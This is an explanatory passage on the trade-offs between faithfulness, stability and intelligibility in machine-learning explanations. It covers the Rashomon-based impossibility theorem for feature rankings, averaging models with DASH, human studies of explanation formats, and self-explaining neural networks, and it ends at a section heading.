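
Much of the literature on SHAP and integrated gradients uses "complete" differently, to mean that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. The theorem doesn't concern that property.

The proof needs one assumption, the Rashomon property, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, some model must give the first more importance and another model must give the second more. The proof is then short:

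1. Take two such features, j and k. Model f gives j more importance, and model f′ gives k more.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking has to keep that order for f′.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put k first in step 2, the same contradiction would arise with f.

The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and it is correct. The proof is short because the definition of stability is very strict. A single fixed ranking can't agree with two models that disagree, and Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this strictness makes their version "trivially impossible". The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether equally accurate models rank features in opposite orders.

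### Correlated features do not always swap places

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that such models exist. Suppose two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their relationship to the outcome and to every other feature unchanged. Swapping their roles inside a trained model then produces an equally accurate model with their importance scores reversed. A training procedure that doesn't favor either feature is equally likely to produce either model, so each feature is equally likely to rank above the other.

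Interchangeable features are a much narrower case than correlated ones, though the paper's title refers to collinear features in general. In its data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their importance ranking stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their ranking flipped between training runs 48% of the time.

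An experiment with artificial data varied both conditions. The table gives the percentage of flips between two features, depending on their correlation and the difference between their true effects on the outcome:

| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

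Features with equal effects swap order half the time, even when their correlation is moderate. At higher correlations, the randomness of training can also reverse the order of features whose effects differ more. The exact thresholds are uncertain, because a second run in the same paper, at a correlation of 0.9, had no reversals once the difference in effects reached 0.2.

### How unequal are the scores?

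A flip matters less if the two scores are nearly equal, so Caraker and colleagues estimate the ratio of the larger score to the smaller for several kinds of model. Their estimates need more assumptions than the theorem does.

| Model | Ratio of scores at correlation ρ | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Axioms about how often trees use each feature |
| Lasso | Infinite | Lasso keeps exactly one feature per correlated group |
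| Random forest with T trees | 1 + O(1/√T), which approaches 1 | Independent trees; the argument is informal |

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits the data on x₁, it captures most of what x₁ and x₂ have in common, leaving only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in x₂ for later trees to use. Under the axioms, T trees then contain T/(2 − ρ²) splits on x₁ and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) on x₂. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of these counts is the ratio in the table.

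At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a split-count ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for those three levels deep and 1.9 for those six levels deep. The formula fits the simplest trees reasonably well once corrected for how little of the signal a single split captures. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the measurements do not support treating them as more precise.

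Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. It often keeps only one of two near-duplicate features, but it can keep both features when their correlation is low, so the claim that the ratio between their scores is infinite "at any correlation" is too strong. Random forests train their trees independently and average them, which spreads the credit evenly. In a large forest, the order of two interchangeable features still flips half the time when the model is retrained, but this matters less because their scores are so close.

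### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

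The paper's introduction goes further and claims that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. The survey didn't test this, because it counted a dataset as unstable even if the only two features that swapped places were near the bottom of the ranking.

The survey also had little statistical power for borderline pairs. A pair counted only if at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, this happens only 32% of the time. The paper gives a power of about 60% in two other places, but its table assigns that figure to a true rate of 15%. Caraker and colleagues infer that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true share is probably 75% to 85%.

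But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. A pair with a true rate of 5% should not count as unstable, yet it reaches the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 100 such pairs would produce seven or eight false alarms on average, and one is enough to label the dataset unstable. This may explain part of the high rate among datasets with many features. The survey is good evidence that the problem is widespread in benchmark data, but the true share of unstable datasets could be higher or lower than 68%.

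Other researchers have found the same kind of instability in neural networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared explanations only when two similarly accurate networks predicted the same class. The networks' most important features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied, and this was clearest on tabular data. The pattern was similar for plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, so it isn't specific to SHAP.

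Some apparent effects of retraining come from the explanation method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and SHAP's random background sample separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), while SHAP's sampling caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000 rows each). In one credit example, two runs of SHAP on the same trained model and the same rejected applicant had none of their top three features in common. Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on the breast cancer data, which has 569 rows. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 380 of 435 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 47 when only SHAP's sample changed.

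Summaries over larger regions of an image may change less when the model is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores whole regions and correlates the scores of differently trained models. Those correlations were stable across training seeds for two image networks. This doesn't show that individual heat maps are stable, since a correlation can stay the same while the underlying maps change.

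Equally accurate models can also disagree in their predictions. Apicella and colleagues found that for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks predicted different classes. Each pool contained many networks, and one differing prediction was enough to count as disagreement, so two randomly chosen networks would disagree much less often. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses the consequences for lending, where one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. It cites earlier work that called this a "crisis of justifiability". A faithful explanation can show the applicant why the lender's model denied the loan, but not why the lender used that model instead of one that would have approved it.

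### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. In the example of the two incomes, half the models have the gradient (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), so the average is (1, 1) and the two incomes tie.

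They argue that only two families of rankings are possible. Rankings based on a single model are faithful and complete, but the order of interchangeable features flips up to half the time. Rankings based on an average are stable but report ties. Other rankings exist, but the paper's proof sets them aside as suboptimal. Alphabetical order, for example, is perfectly stable and complete but contradicts half the models on every interchangeable pair. The proof also excludes methods that report probabilities or ranges instead of one order.

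Averaging doesn't produce a usable tie by itself. Two averages over a finite number of models almost never match exactly, and if the features are truly interchangeable, either one is equally likely to come out ahead, however many models there are. The method therefore needs a statistical test:

Z = |D̄| / (s/√M)

Here D̄ is the average difference between the two features' importance, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Z is below 1.96, the user reports a tie. Suppose the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With 25 models, Z is 1 and the features tie. With 100 models and the same average and standard deviation, Z is 2 and one feature ranks higher. A tie can therefore mean that the features matter equally or that the user trained too few models to tell.

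Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and report that this brought flips below 1% on artificial data. Elsewhere in the paper, 25 models left a flip rate of 3% to 4%. The two cell measurements in the breast cancer data still flipped 29.8% of the time, and two monthly bill amounts in a Taiwanese credit dataset 16% of the time. The paper also reports no flips for the cell measurements with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact. There were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 different models was identical.

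Their formula is a better guide to the number of models than a fixed 25. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the number of models M has to be at least 2.71 × s²/Δ², where s is the standard deviation and Δ is the true difference in importance. A difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1 requires 68 models, and the cell measurements require about 120.

The result also depends on which models go into the average. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic-regression models that tell tumours from normal tissue, varying the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). The most and least strongly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. Bensmail then simulated researchers who average over a range of settings and report the top 50 genes. The averaged list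 shared 41 genes with its closest single model, and the range the researcher chose largely determined which model that was. One gene, HMGCS2, was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data but in none of 50 simulated reports. Varying only the seed, as DASH can, would not have revealed this.

Apicella and colleagues advise reporting a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature tops the ranking, with any averaged explanation. In the income example, x₁ averages 1 because it scores 2 in half the models and 0 in the other half, and a measure of spread would show that the models disagree.

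### Which model should an explanation describe?

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 equally plausible models and five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the denial depended on which model the lender used. When income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, they recommend averaging and telling the applicant that the two are jointly the main risk factors.

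That notice would be stable, but it could be wrong about the model that made the decision. The US rule on credit denials requires a faithful explanation, and only one model scored the application. Suppose the lender uses the model 2x₁ and someone mistyped x₁ in an applicant's file, so x₁ and x₂ no longer match and the two models give different scores. A notice based on the average gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight, so an applicant who checks x₂ first and finds it correct may not notice the error in x₁.

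An applicant who wants to know why their application failed needs a faithful explanation of the deployed model, even if another training run would have led to a different explanation. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole set of models and that a single fixed model has a reproducible feature ranking. The same limit applies to their claim that a SHAP audit for discrimination is a coin flip when a proxy for race, such as a postcode, is correlated with a legitimate feature. Auditors who retrain the model may reach opposite conclusions, but those who examine the deployed model with an exact method will agree.

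The average is more useful when the question extends beyond one model, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a single model can then mislead. An applicant who plans to reapply next year, after the lender has retrained its model, needs advice that is likely to hold for the next model too. A biologist who publishes a list of genes makes a claim about tumours, and a gene that drops off the list when the model is retrained with a new seed is weak evidence for that claim. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's training procedure tends to produce models that rely on postcodes.

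An explanation can sometimes be both faithful and stable if it scores groups of features. The scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2 in both models, so reporting a score of 2 for income is faithful to each model and stays the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting such group totals. A total suits two records of the same income, but a total for income and debt would not tell an applicant which one to change.

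The lender could also score applications with the mean of the two models, (2x₁ + 2x₂)/2 = x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (1, 1), so the tie is a faithful description of the model in use. Signed SHAP scores average in the same way, but DASH averages their absolute sizes, so it would overstate a feature that raises the output in some models and lowers it in others.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tested a related design, an ensemble that abstains when its models don't agree clearly enough. Ensembles of ten models gave more consistent feature attributions than single models and usually abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs. A lender using one would have to run ten models for every application and find another way to decide the applications on which the ensemble abstains.

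## How is intelligibility tested, and when does it conflict with faithfulness?

An explanation can be faithful to a lender's model and stay the same after retraining, but be too long or technical for a loan applicant to use. Researchers can estimate faithfulness and stability without human participants. Intelligibility depends on the reader, so the direct way to test it is to give people explanations and see what they can do with them.

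### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the more rigorous options into three kinds:

- **Application-grounded evaluation:** people do a real task with the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients. An important comparison is how well people do with explanations that other people wrote.
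- **Human-grounded evaluation:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation:** nobody takes part, and a number such as the count of features stands in for intelligibility. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the number is a good substitute.

A real task provides the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful, but it takes up experts' time. Most studies with people therefore use simplified tasks, of which three are common:

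| Task | What the participant does | What a good result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two explanations | Plausibility |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation | Intelligibility and faithfulness together |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees the input, output and explanation, and finds a change that would alter the output | Intelligibility and faithfulness together |

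The right-hand column follows Pinto and Paquette. In a forced choice, people can pick the explanation that fits their intuitions without understanding either one. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mistake, which they call confirmation bias, in which a viewer sees a heatmap highlight an object and concludes that the network uses the object, when it may be using something else.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" for a slightly different task, predicting the output for a changed input. Participants who do this by adding and subtracting importance scores are doing the infidelity test by hand, so the result depends on which changes the tester asks about. With the film review, occlusion scores would give them the right answer for removing one word and the wrong answer for removing both, while Shapley values would do the reverse.

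Simulation results can be hard to interpret. People may predict badly because the explanation is unfaithful or because they misread it, and they may predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, anyone who can recognise a dog can predict, without looking at the heatmap, that an accurate network will answer "dog". A good experiment therefore uses a task that people can't do unaided, or compares people who see the explanation with a group that doesn't.

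Pinto and Paquette acknowledge another gap in a questionnaire of their own, which can't test plausibility and tests intelligibility only at a surface level. Participants see a grid of 24 features across five student actions and predict whether a network will flag the student for "gaming the system", which means getting through a task by tricks such as guessing or extracting answers from the hints. The features are labelled only v01 to v24, so a careful participant could get every question right without knowing what any feature means.

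### What happens when people use explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much faithfulness matters to readers. They showed 200 participants curves of 200 points each. Each curve wandered at random, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added somewhere. The peak or valley was 30 points wide and no more prominent than the random bumps. A heatmap marked its location but not its type, so participants had to look at the curve there and work out the rule.

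The researchers simulated an AI that always followed this rule, so they knew the correct explanation and could slide the highlight sideways to make the explanation worse by exact amounts. Each participant predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without.

| Overlap of the highlight with the true location | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who could describe the rule |
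|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Sliding the highlight by 9 points, which leaves a 70% overlap, removed most of the benefit. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55% overlap, and suggest a threshold below which further errors don't matter. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already within five percentage points of guessing, so it had little room to fall.

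Many people did poorly even with a perfectly faithful explanation. In the group with correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule afterwards, and 9 described a wrong one. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% with the correct ones. Asking people whether they understand an explanation therefore can't replace testing them.

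*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two formats for explaining how a network classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. To control for faithfulness, the study used explanations that agreed with the network on 90% of the examples in both formats. The 340 participants had to predict the network's classifications. One group learned from a small decision tree (rules), another from a list of numbers to multiply by the attributes and add up (weights), and a third from a mixture of the two.

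| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict the output with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict the output without the explanation in view | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: alter the output by changing one attribute | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither rules nor weights were better overall. Rules did better on the mushrooms, perhaps because the effects of their attributes were less linear, although the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Rules were harder to remember. On the wines, people who had learned the tree were right 74.8% of the time when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. For people who had learned the weights, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

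These figures probably overstate how well the public would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check. Nearly half of those who took the check failed it, which suggests that many people find even these small explanations hard to read.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a more realistic task. Its 320 participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The researchers had slightly altered a third of the photographs to make the network fail.

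| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap that ignores the network, made by a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture, did about as well as Grad-CAM, so success on a task like this is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Extremal perturbation searches for the small areas of an image that best preserve the network's score. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation. On the altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people agree with the network's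 mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predict how much a heatmap helps people. They used three common scores that compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22, and for most combinations of method and dataset it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

The scores measure plausibility, so we can't tell from this result whether deletion tests or infidelity would have done better. The result also covers only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so someone who accepted every label would have been right every time, however bad the heatmap. Baer and colleagues cite a broader study, by Colin and colleagues, that found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with the more faithful explanations.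 But the methods also produced maps of different complexity, which could explain the result.

### Measuring intelligibility without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers often measure the size of an explanation instead. They may report the number of features or concepts it contains, the depth of a decision tree, or sparsity, which is the share of scores that are zero. They assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

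Length is only part of what makes an explanation readable. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and ask how to compare a model that uses a few features with one that uses a few example cases. An example case contains far more information than a feature. Readability may also depend on whether the units are grouped, whether they interact and what the reader already knows. A doctor may treat "neurological disorder" as one unit where a layperson would need a list of diseases. Experts may prefer a longer explanation if it confirms facts they know.

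Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the length of their explanations, using weights for three or six attributes and trees two or three levels deep, and found no significant effect. Within this range, the format of the explanation mattered more than its length, but the range is too narrow to show that people could cope with 60 weights.

Another common proxy is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly importance is spread over the n parts of an explanation. With the scores x sorted from smallest to largest,

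G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if all the scores are equal and close to 1 if a few of many parts have nearly all the importance. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher value to indicate a simpler explanation.

The Gini index can be misleading because adding useless concepts to an explanation can raise it. An explanation with two equally important concepts has an index of 0. If a developer adds eight concepts with no importance, the index rises to 0.8. An explanation with a single concept, which would be the easiest to read, also scores 0. In the FACE experiments, the index rose as the researchers increased the number of concepts from 5 to 50. They take this to mean that the concepts became more selective, but some of the rise may come from the formula. The index is safer for comparing explanations with the same number of parts.

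### When a faithful explanation is too long

Shortening an explanation usually leaves out factors that affected the prediction. Suppose a loan model adds up 20 factors. Three of them raise an applicant's risk score by 1 each, and the other 17 raise it by 0.2 each. A notice that lists only the top three is easy to read, and every line is true. But the 17 missing factors contribute 3.4 of the 6.4 total, so an applicant who fixed everything on the notice would still have more than half of the original risk score. The lender could add the line "17 smaller factors: 3.4", which would show the applicant how much the list leaves out but not what those factors were.

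*Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a delicate trade-off between a model that people can interpret and a less interpretable one that represents the behaviour better. The gap between the two can be large, as in a network for detecting students who game the system. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) trained this network so that its only learned parameters are patterns of student actions. It flags a student whose actions match at least one pattern, so the full list of patterns is a faithful explanation of the network.

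That list has 132 patterns with an average of 12 features each, or about 1,600 conditions, even though Pinto and Paquette added a penalty during training to discourage patterns with many features. An earlier model, based on how a human expert recognises the behaviour, has 13 patterns with an average of about 5 features, or 66 conditions. The two models are about equally accurate. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the expert's labels and 1 is perfect agreement, the network scored 0.319 and the expert patterns scored 0.330.

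How much this matters depends on what a teacher wants to know. If the network flags a student, the teacher needs to see only the pattern that matched, and 12 features are manageable. The explanation for an unflagged student is that none of the 132 patterns matched, and there is no obvious way to shorten that. A teacher who wants to predict what the network will do with next year's students would also need the whole list. Pinto and Paquette believe their explanations are intelligible as well as faithful, but they left tests with people to future work. So far only faithfulness is well supported, because it follows from how they built the network.

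### When a faithful explanation looks wrong

A short explanation can still look wrong to people if the model works in an unexpected way. FACE is a method for finding the concepts that an image network uses. Like an earlier method called CRAFT, it rewrites the network's internal activity as a mixture of a small number of concepts. CRAFT only tries to reproduce the activity, and it can lose details that matter to the prediction. For photographs of trains that the network had classified correctly, the activity that CRAFT rebuilt from its concepts gave the right answer only 40% of the time. FACE adds a second term to the quantity it minimises:

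½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here A is the original activity and UWᵀ is its reconstruction from the concepts. The function h turns activity into a prediction, KL measures how far apart the two predictions are, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. On ImageNet with one standard network, the score on a deletion test rose from 0.75 with CRAFT to 0.89 with FACE.

FACE's concepts were more faithful than CRAFT's but sometimes less intuitive. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur first. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair and FACE highlighted parts of the face. In a forced choice, many people would probably prefer the hair explanation. But "the network relies on the face" is just as easy to understand, and a developer would learn more from it. Faithfulness therefore conflicts with plausibility here, but perhaps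 not with intelligibility. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this with people.

Developers can also make explanations look right by training the model to produce better-looking ones, which is called explanation-guided learning. The experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* used pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, which was either a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. They then tried two ways of steering the network towards the clothing:

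- **Constraining the explanation:** training penalised the network if its gradient map highlighted anything outside the item of clothing, or rewarded it if the map matched the item's outline.
- **Changing the pictures:** the network also trained on pictures that showed only the clothing, or learned to be unsure when the clothing was missing.

Constraining the explanation increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut stopped matching the label. Changing the pictures improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. The models whose predictions held up best did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

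The researchers measured faithfulness with a perturbation test and found that it improved only in some cases. On the convolutional network, the gains were mainly in gradient explanations, after training that constrained those explanations. When the background was a shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six explanation methods became less faithful.

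When the shortcut was the coloured square, combining the techniques made the network more accurate, reduced its reliance on the square and moved the explanations onto the clothing, but made the explanations less faithful. The researchers suggest that the explanations changed more than the network did. If so, the network was still using the square to some extent, but a user could conclude from the new heatmaps that it had stopped. The original heatmaps, which highlighted the square, were less plausible but more faithful. The experiments measured plausibility as overlap with the outline of the clothing, and no people judged the explanations, so the results don't show how many users would be misled.

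### Can an approximate explanation be good enough?

Some researchers argue that it is often fine for readable explanations to leave things out. According to Pinto and Paquette, Liao and Varshney hold that an approximate explanation can give "sufficient understanding" to a specific user with a specific task. Pinto and Paquette reply that an explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful in every context but still needs a high level of faithfulness to be useful.

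The argument for approximation is reasonable, since nobody could use a complete account of a large network, but whether an approximation is good enough depends heavily on the task. In the wine experiment, people using the decision tree correctly predicted the network's output 74.8% of the time, which might be enough for a shopper who wants a rough idea of how the network rates wine. When people used the same kind of explanation to alter the output, they succeeded only 26.8% of the time, which would be too unreliable for a winemaker who wanted a better rating.

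Part of the difference arises because working backwards from an explanation is harder than applying it. The tree's lack of faithfulness probably contributed too. Although the tree agreed with the network on 90% of the examples, its thresholds could still be in the wrong places. Participants who changed an attribute just enough to cross one of the tree's thresholds would then often fail to change the network's answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found signs of this when they simulated the participants' reasoning on a computer.

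Anyone who defends an approximate explanation as good enough should therefore test it on the intended task, with the people who will do that task. They should also tell readers what the explanation is not suitable for. A loan applicant will read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix, even if the lender checked only that the list predicts the model's decisions.

### Explanations that are easy to read but unstable

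Brevity can also make an explanation less stable. LIME's few large patches are much easier to read than a score for every pixel, but they tend to change abruptly.

The jumps come from the cut-off. Suppose LIME scores ten patches of an image and shows the top three, and the third and fourth have scores of 0.31 and 0.30. A slight change in the image swaps the two scores. The full list of ten scores moves by a distance of only 0.014. In the list the user sees, where hidden patches count as zero, the fourth patch replaces the third, and the list moves by 0.44, about 31 times as far. If LIME showed more patches, the cut-off would fall among less important ones, and a swap between scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would move the visible list by only 0.03. The longer explanation is more stable, but it takes more effort to read.

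Averaging pixel scores over a large area tends to cancel out random variation, which may be one reason why Grad-CAM's coarse maps change less under noise than pixel-level maps do. Coarse maps can also be easier to read. Nguyen and colleagues planned to include gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP in their study, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. So intelligibility and stability conflict when a method drops everything below a cut-off, but they can improve together when it combines small features into larger ones. A developer who needs a short list of patches can make it change less abruptly by fading out patches near the cut-off instead of removing them. This also shows readers which patches only just made the list.

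## Can a model be built to meet all three properties?

Most of the methods discussed so far explain networks trained only to make accurate predictions. A developer who controls the training can instead design a network whose explanation consists of the quantities used to compute its prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this in 2018 with the self-explaining neural network (SENN), and tried to secure faithfulness, stability and intelligibility during training.

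### From a linear model to a self-explaining network

They started from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People can read such a model because each feature corresponds to something in the data, each coefficient shows how much its feature counts and in which direction, and addition keeps the contributions apart. Linear models are often too simple to be accurate, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalised theirs in three steps:

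1. Let the coefficients depend on the input. A neural network computes a new list of coefficients, θ(x), for each input x.
2. Replace raw features with a small number of concepts. A second network, the concept encoder, computes h(x), which records how strongly each concept is present.
3. Combine the two with a simple rule that keeps the contributions separate. In their experiments the rule is always a sum.

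With k concepts, the prediction is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each class. Suppose an image of a digit has concept values of 2 and 0.5, and the coefficients for the class "7" are 1.5 and −1. The first concept adds 3 to the score for "7" and the second subtracts 0.5, so the score is 2.5.

This form guarantees little by itself, because almost any function fits it. For example, the output of a model that computes x² can be written as θ(x) times x, where the coefficient θ(x) equals x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3. Someone who read it like a regression coefficient would expect a rise of 0.1 in x to raise the output by 0.3, but the output rises by 0.61 because the slope there is 6.

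Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty for the gap between the model's real gradient and the gradient it would have if the coefficients were constant:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here Jₕ(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each concept with respect to each input feature. In the x² example the only concept is x itself, so the Jacobian is 1 and the penalty at x = 3 is 6 − 3 = 3. The full training loss is

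L = L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ + ξL_h(x, x̂)

The first term, L_y, measures classification errors. The third, L_h, measures how badly a decoder network rebuilds the input, as x̂, from the concepts alone. The settings λ and ξ weight the second and third terms.

| Property | Part of the design meant to secure it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The prediction is the sum of the concepts' contributions |
| Stability | The gradient penalty, L_θ |
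| Intelligibility | Few concepts, only some of them active for each input; the decoder, which forces them to keep relevant information; and prototypes, the training examples that activate each concept most |

The penalty does less for stability than the table suggests. By the product rule, it equals the length of Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), which can be zero even when the coefficients change, as long as the weighted changes cancel. For example, if the concepts are the raw features and the function is max(x₁, x₂), the coefficients (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger give the right output and match the gradient on both sides. The penalty is therefore zero, yet the explanation jumps where the two features are equal. A neural network with continuous coefficients can't jump, but it can switch from one pair of coefficients to the other within a strip so narrow that the average penalty hardly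 rises. A low penalty therefore shows that the coefficients match the model's local slopes, which is a kind of faithfulness, but the explanation is stable only if those slopes are stable too.

### What the 2018 experiments found

| Data | SENN's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested | 99.11% without the penalty |
| COMPAS | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |
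| CIFAR-10 | 78.56% | No direct comparison |

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but classifying digits is an easy task. On COMPAS, an ordinary neural network would have been a better comparison than logistic regression, because the question is how much accuracy a network loses when it is made self-explaining. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the CIFAR-10 result as on par with regularised models of the same size. A reviewer of the paper for the NeurIPS conference asked whether SENN could match the accuracy of an ordinary deep network.

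To test faithfulness, they correlated the coefficients with the drops in probability from setting each coefficient to zero. This removes the product of the coefficient and the concept's value, θᵢhᵢ, from the score, but the test compares the drop with θᵢ alone. If two concepts have values of 0.1 and 2 and coefficients of 3 and 1, the first has the larger coefficient but contributes only 0.3, while the second contributes 2. In their review and replication, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and two fellow graduate students (2020) point out that readers should therefore look at the product. A positive coefficient also counts against a class if the concept's value is negative.

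Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability as the worst-case ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. On their conference poster, the ratio for one image of a 7 is 0.01 for SENN, 0.91 to 1.45 for the gradient-based methods, 1.66 for occlusion and 6.23 for LIME. But the change in the input is measured in concepts for SENN and in pixels for the other methods. The size of SENN's lead means little, because multiplying every concept value by 100 and dividing every coefficient by 100 would make its ratio 10,000 times smaller without changing the network's predictions.

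Comparisons between versions of SENN are better evidence. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, a stronger penalty generally lowered the ratio. The concepts there were the raw features, so no encoder could distort the result. For two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in recorded race, the network trained with the penalty gave more similar explanations than the one trained without it.

Nobody tested whether people understood the explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola inspected the prototypes and judged that one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylised 2s. In one of their examples, SENN mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation helped to diagnose the error because it suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

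### The concepts are the weak point

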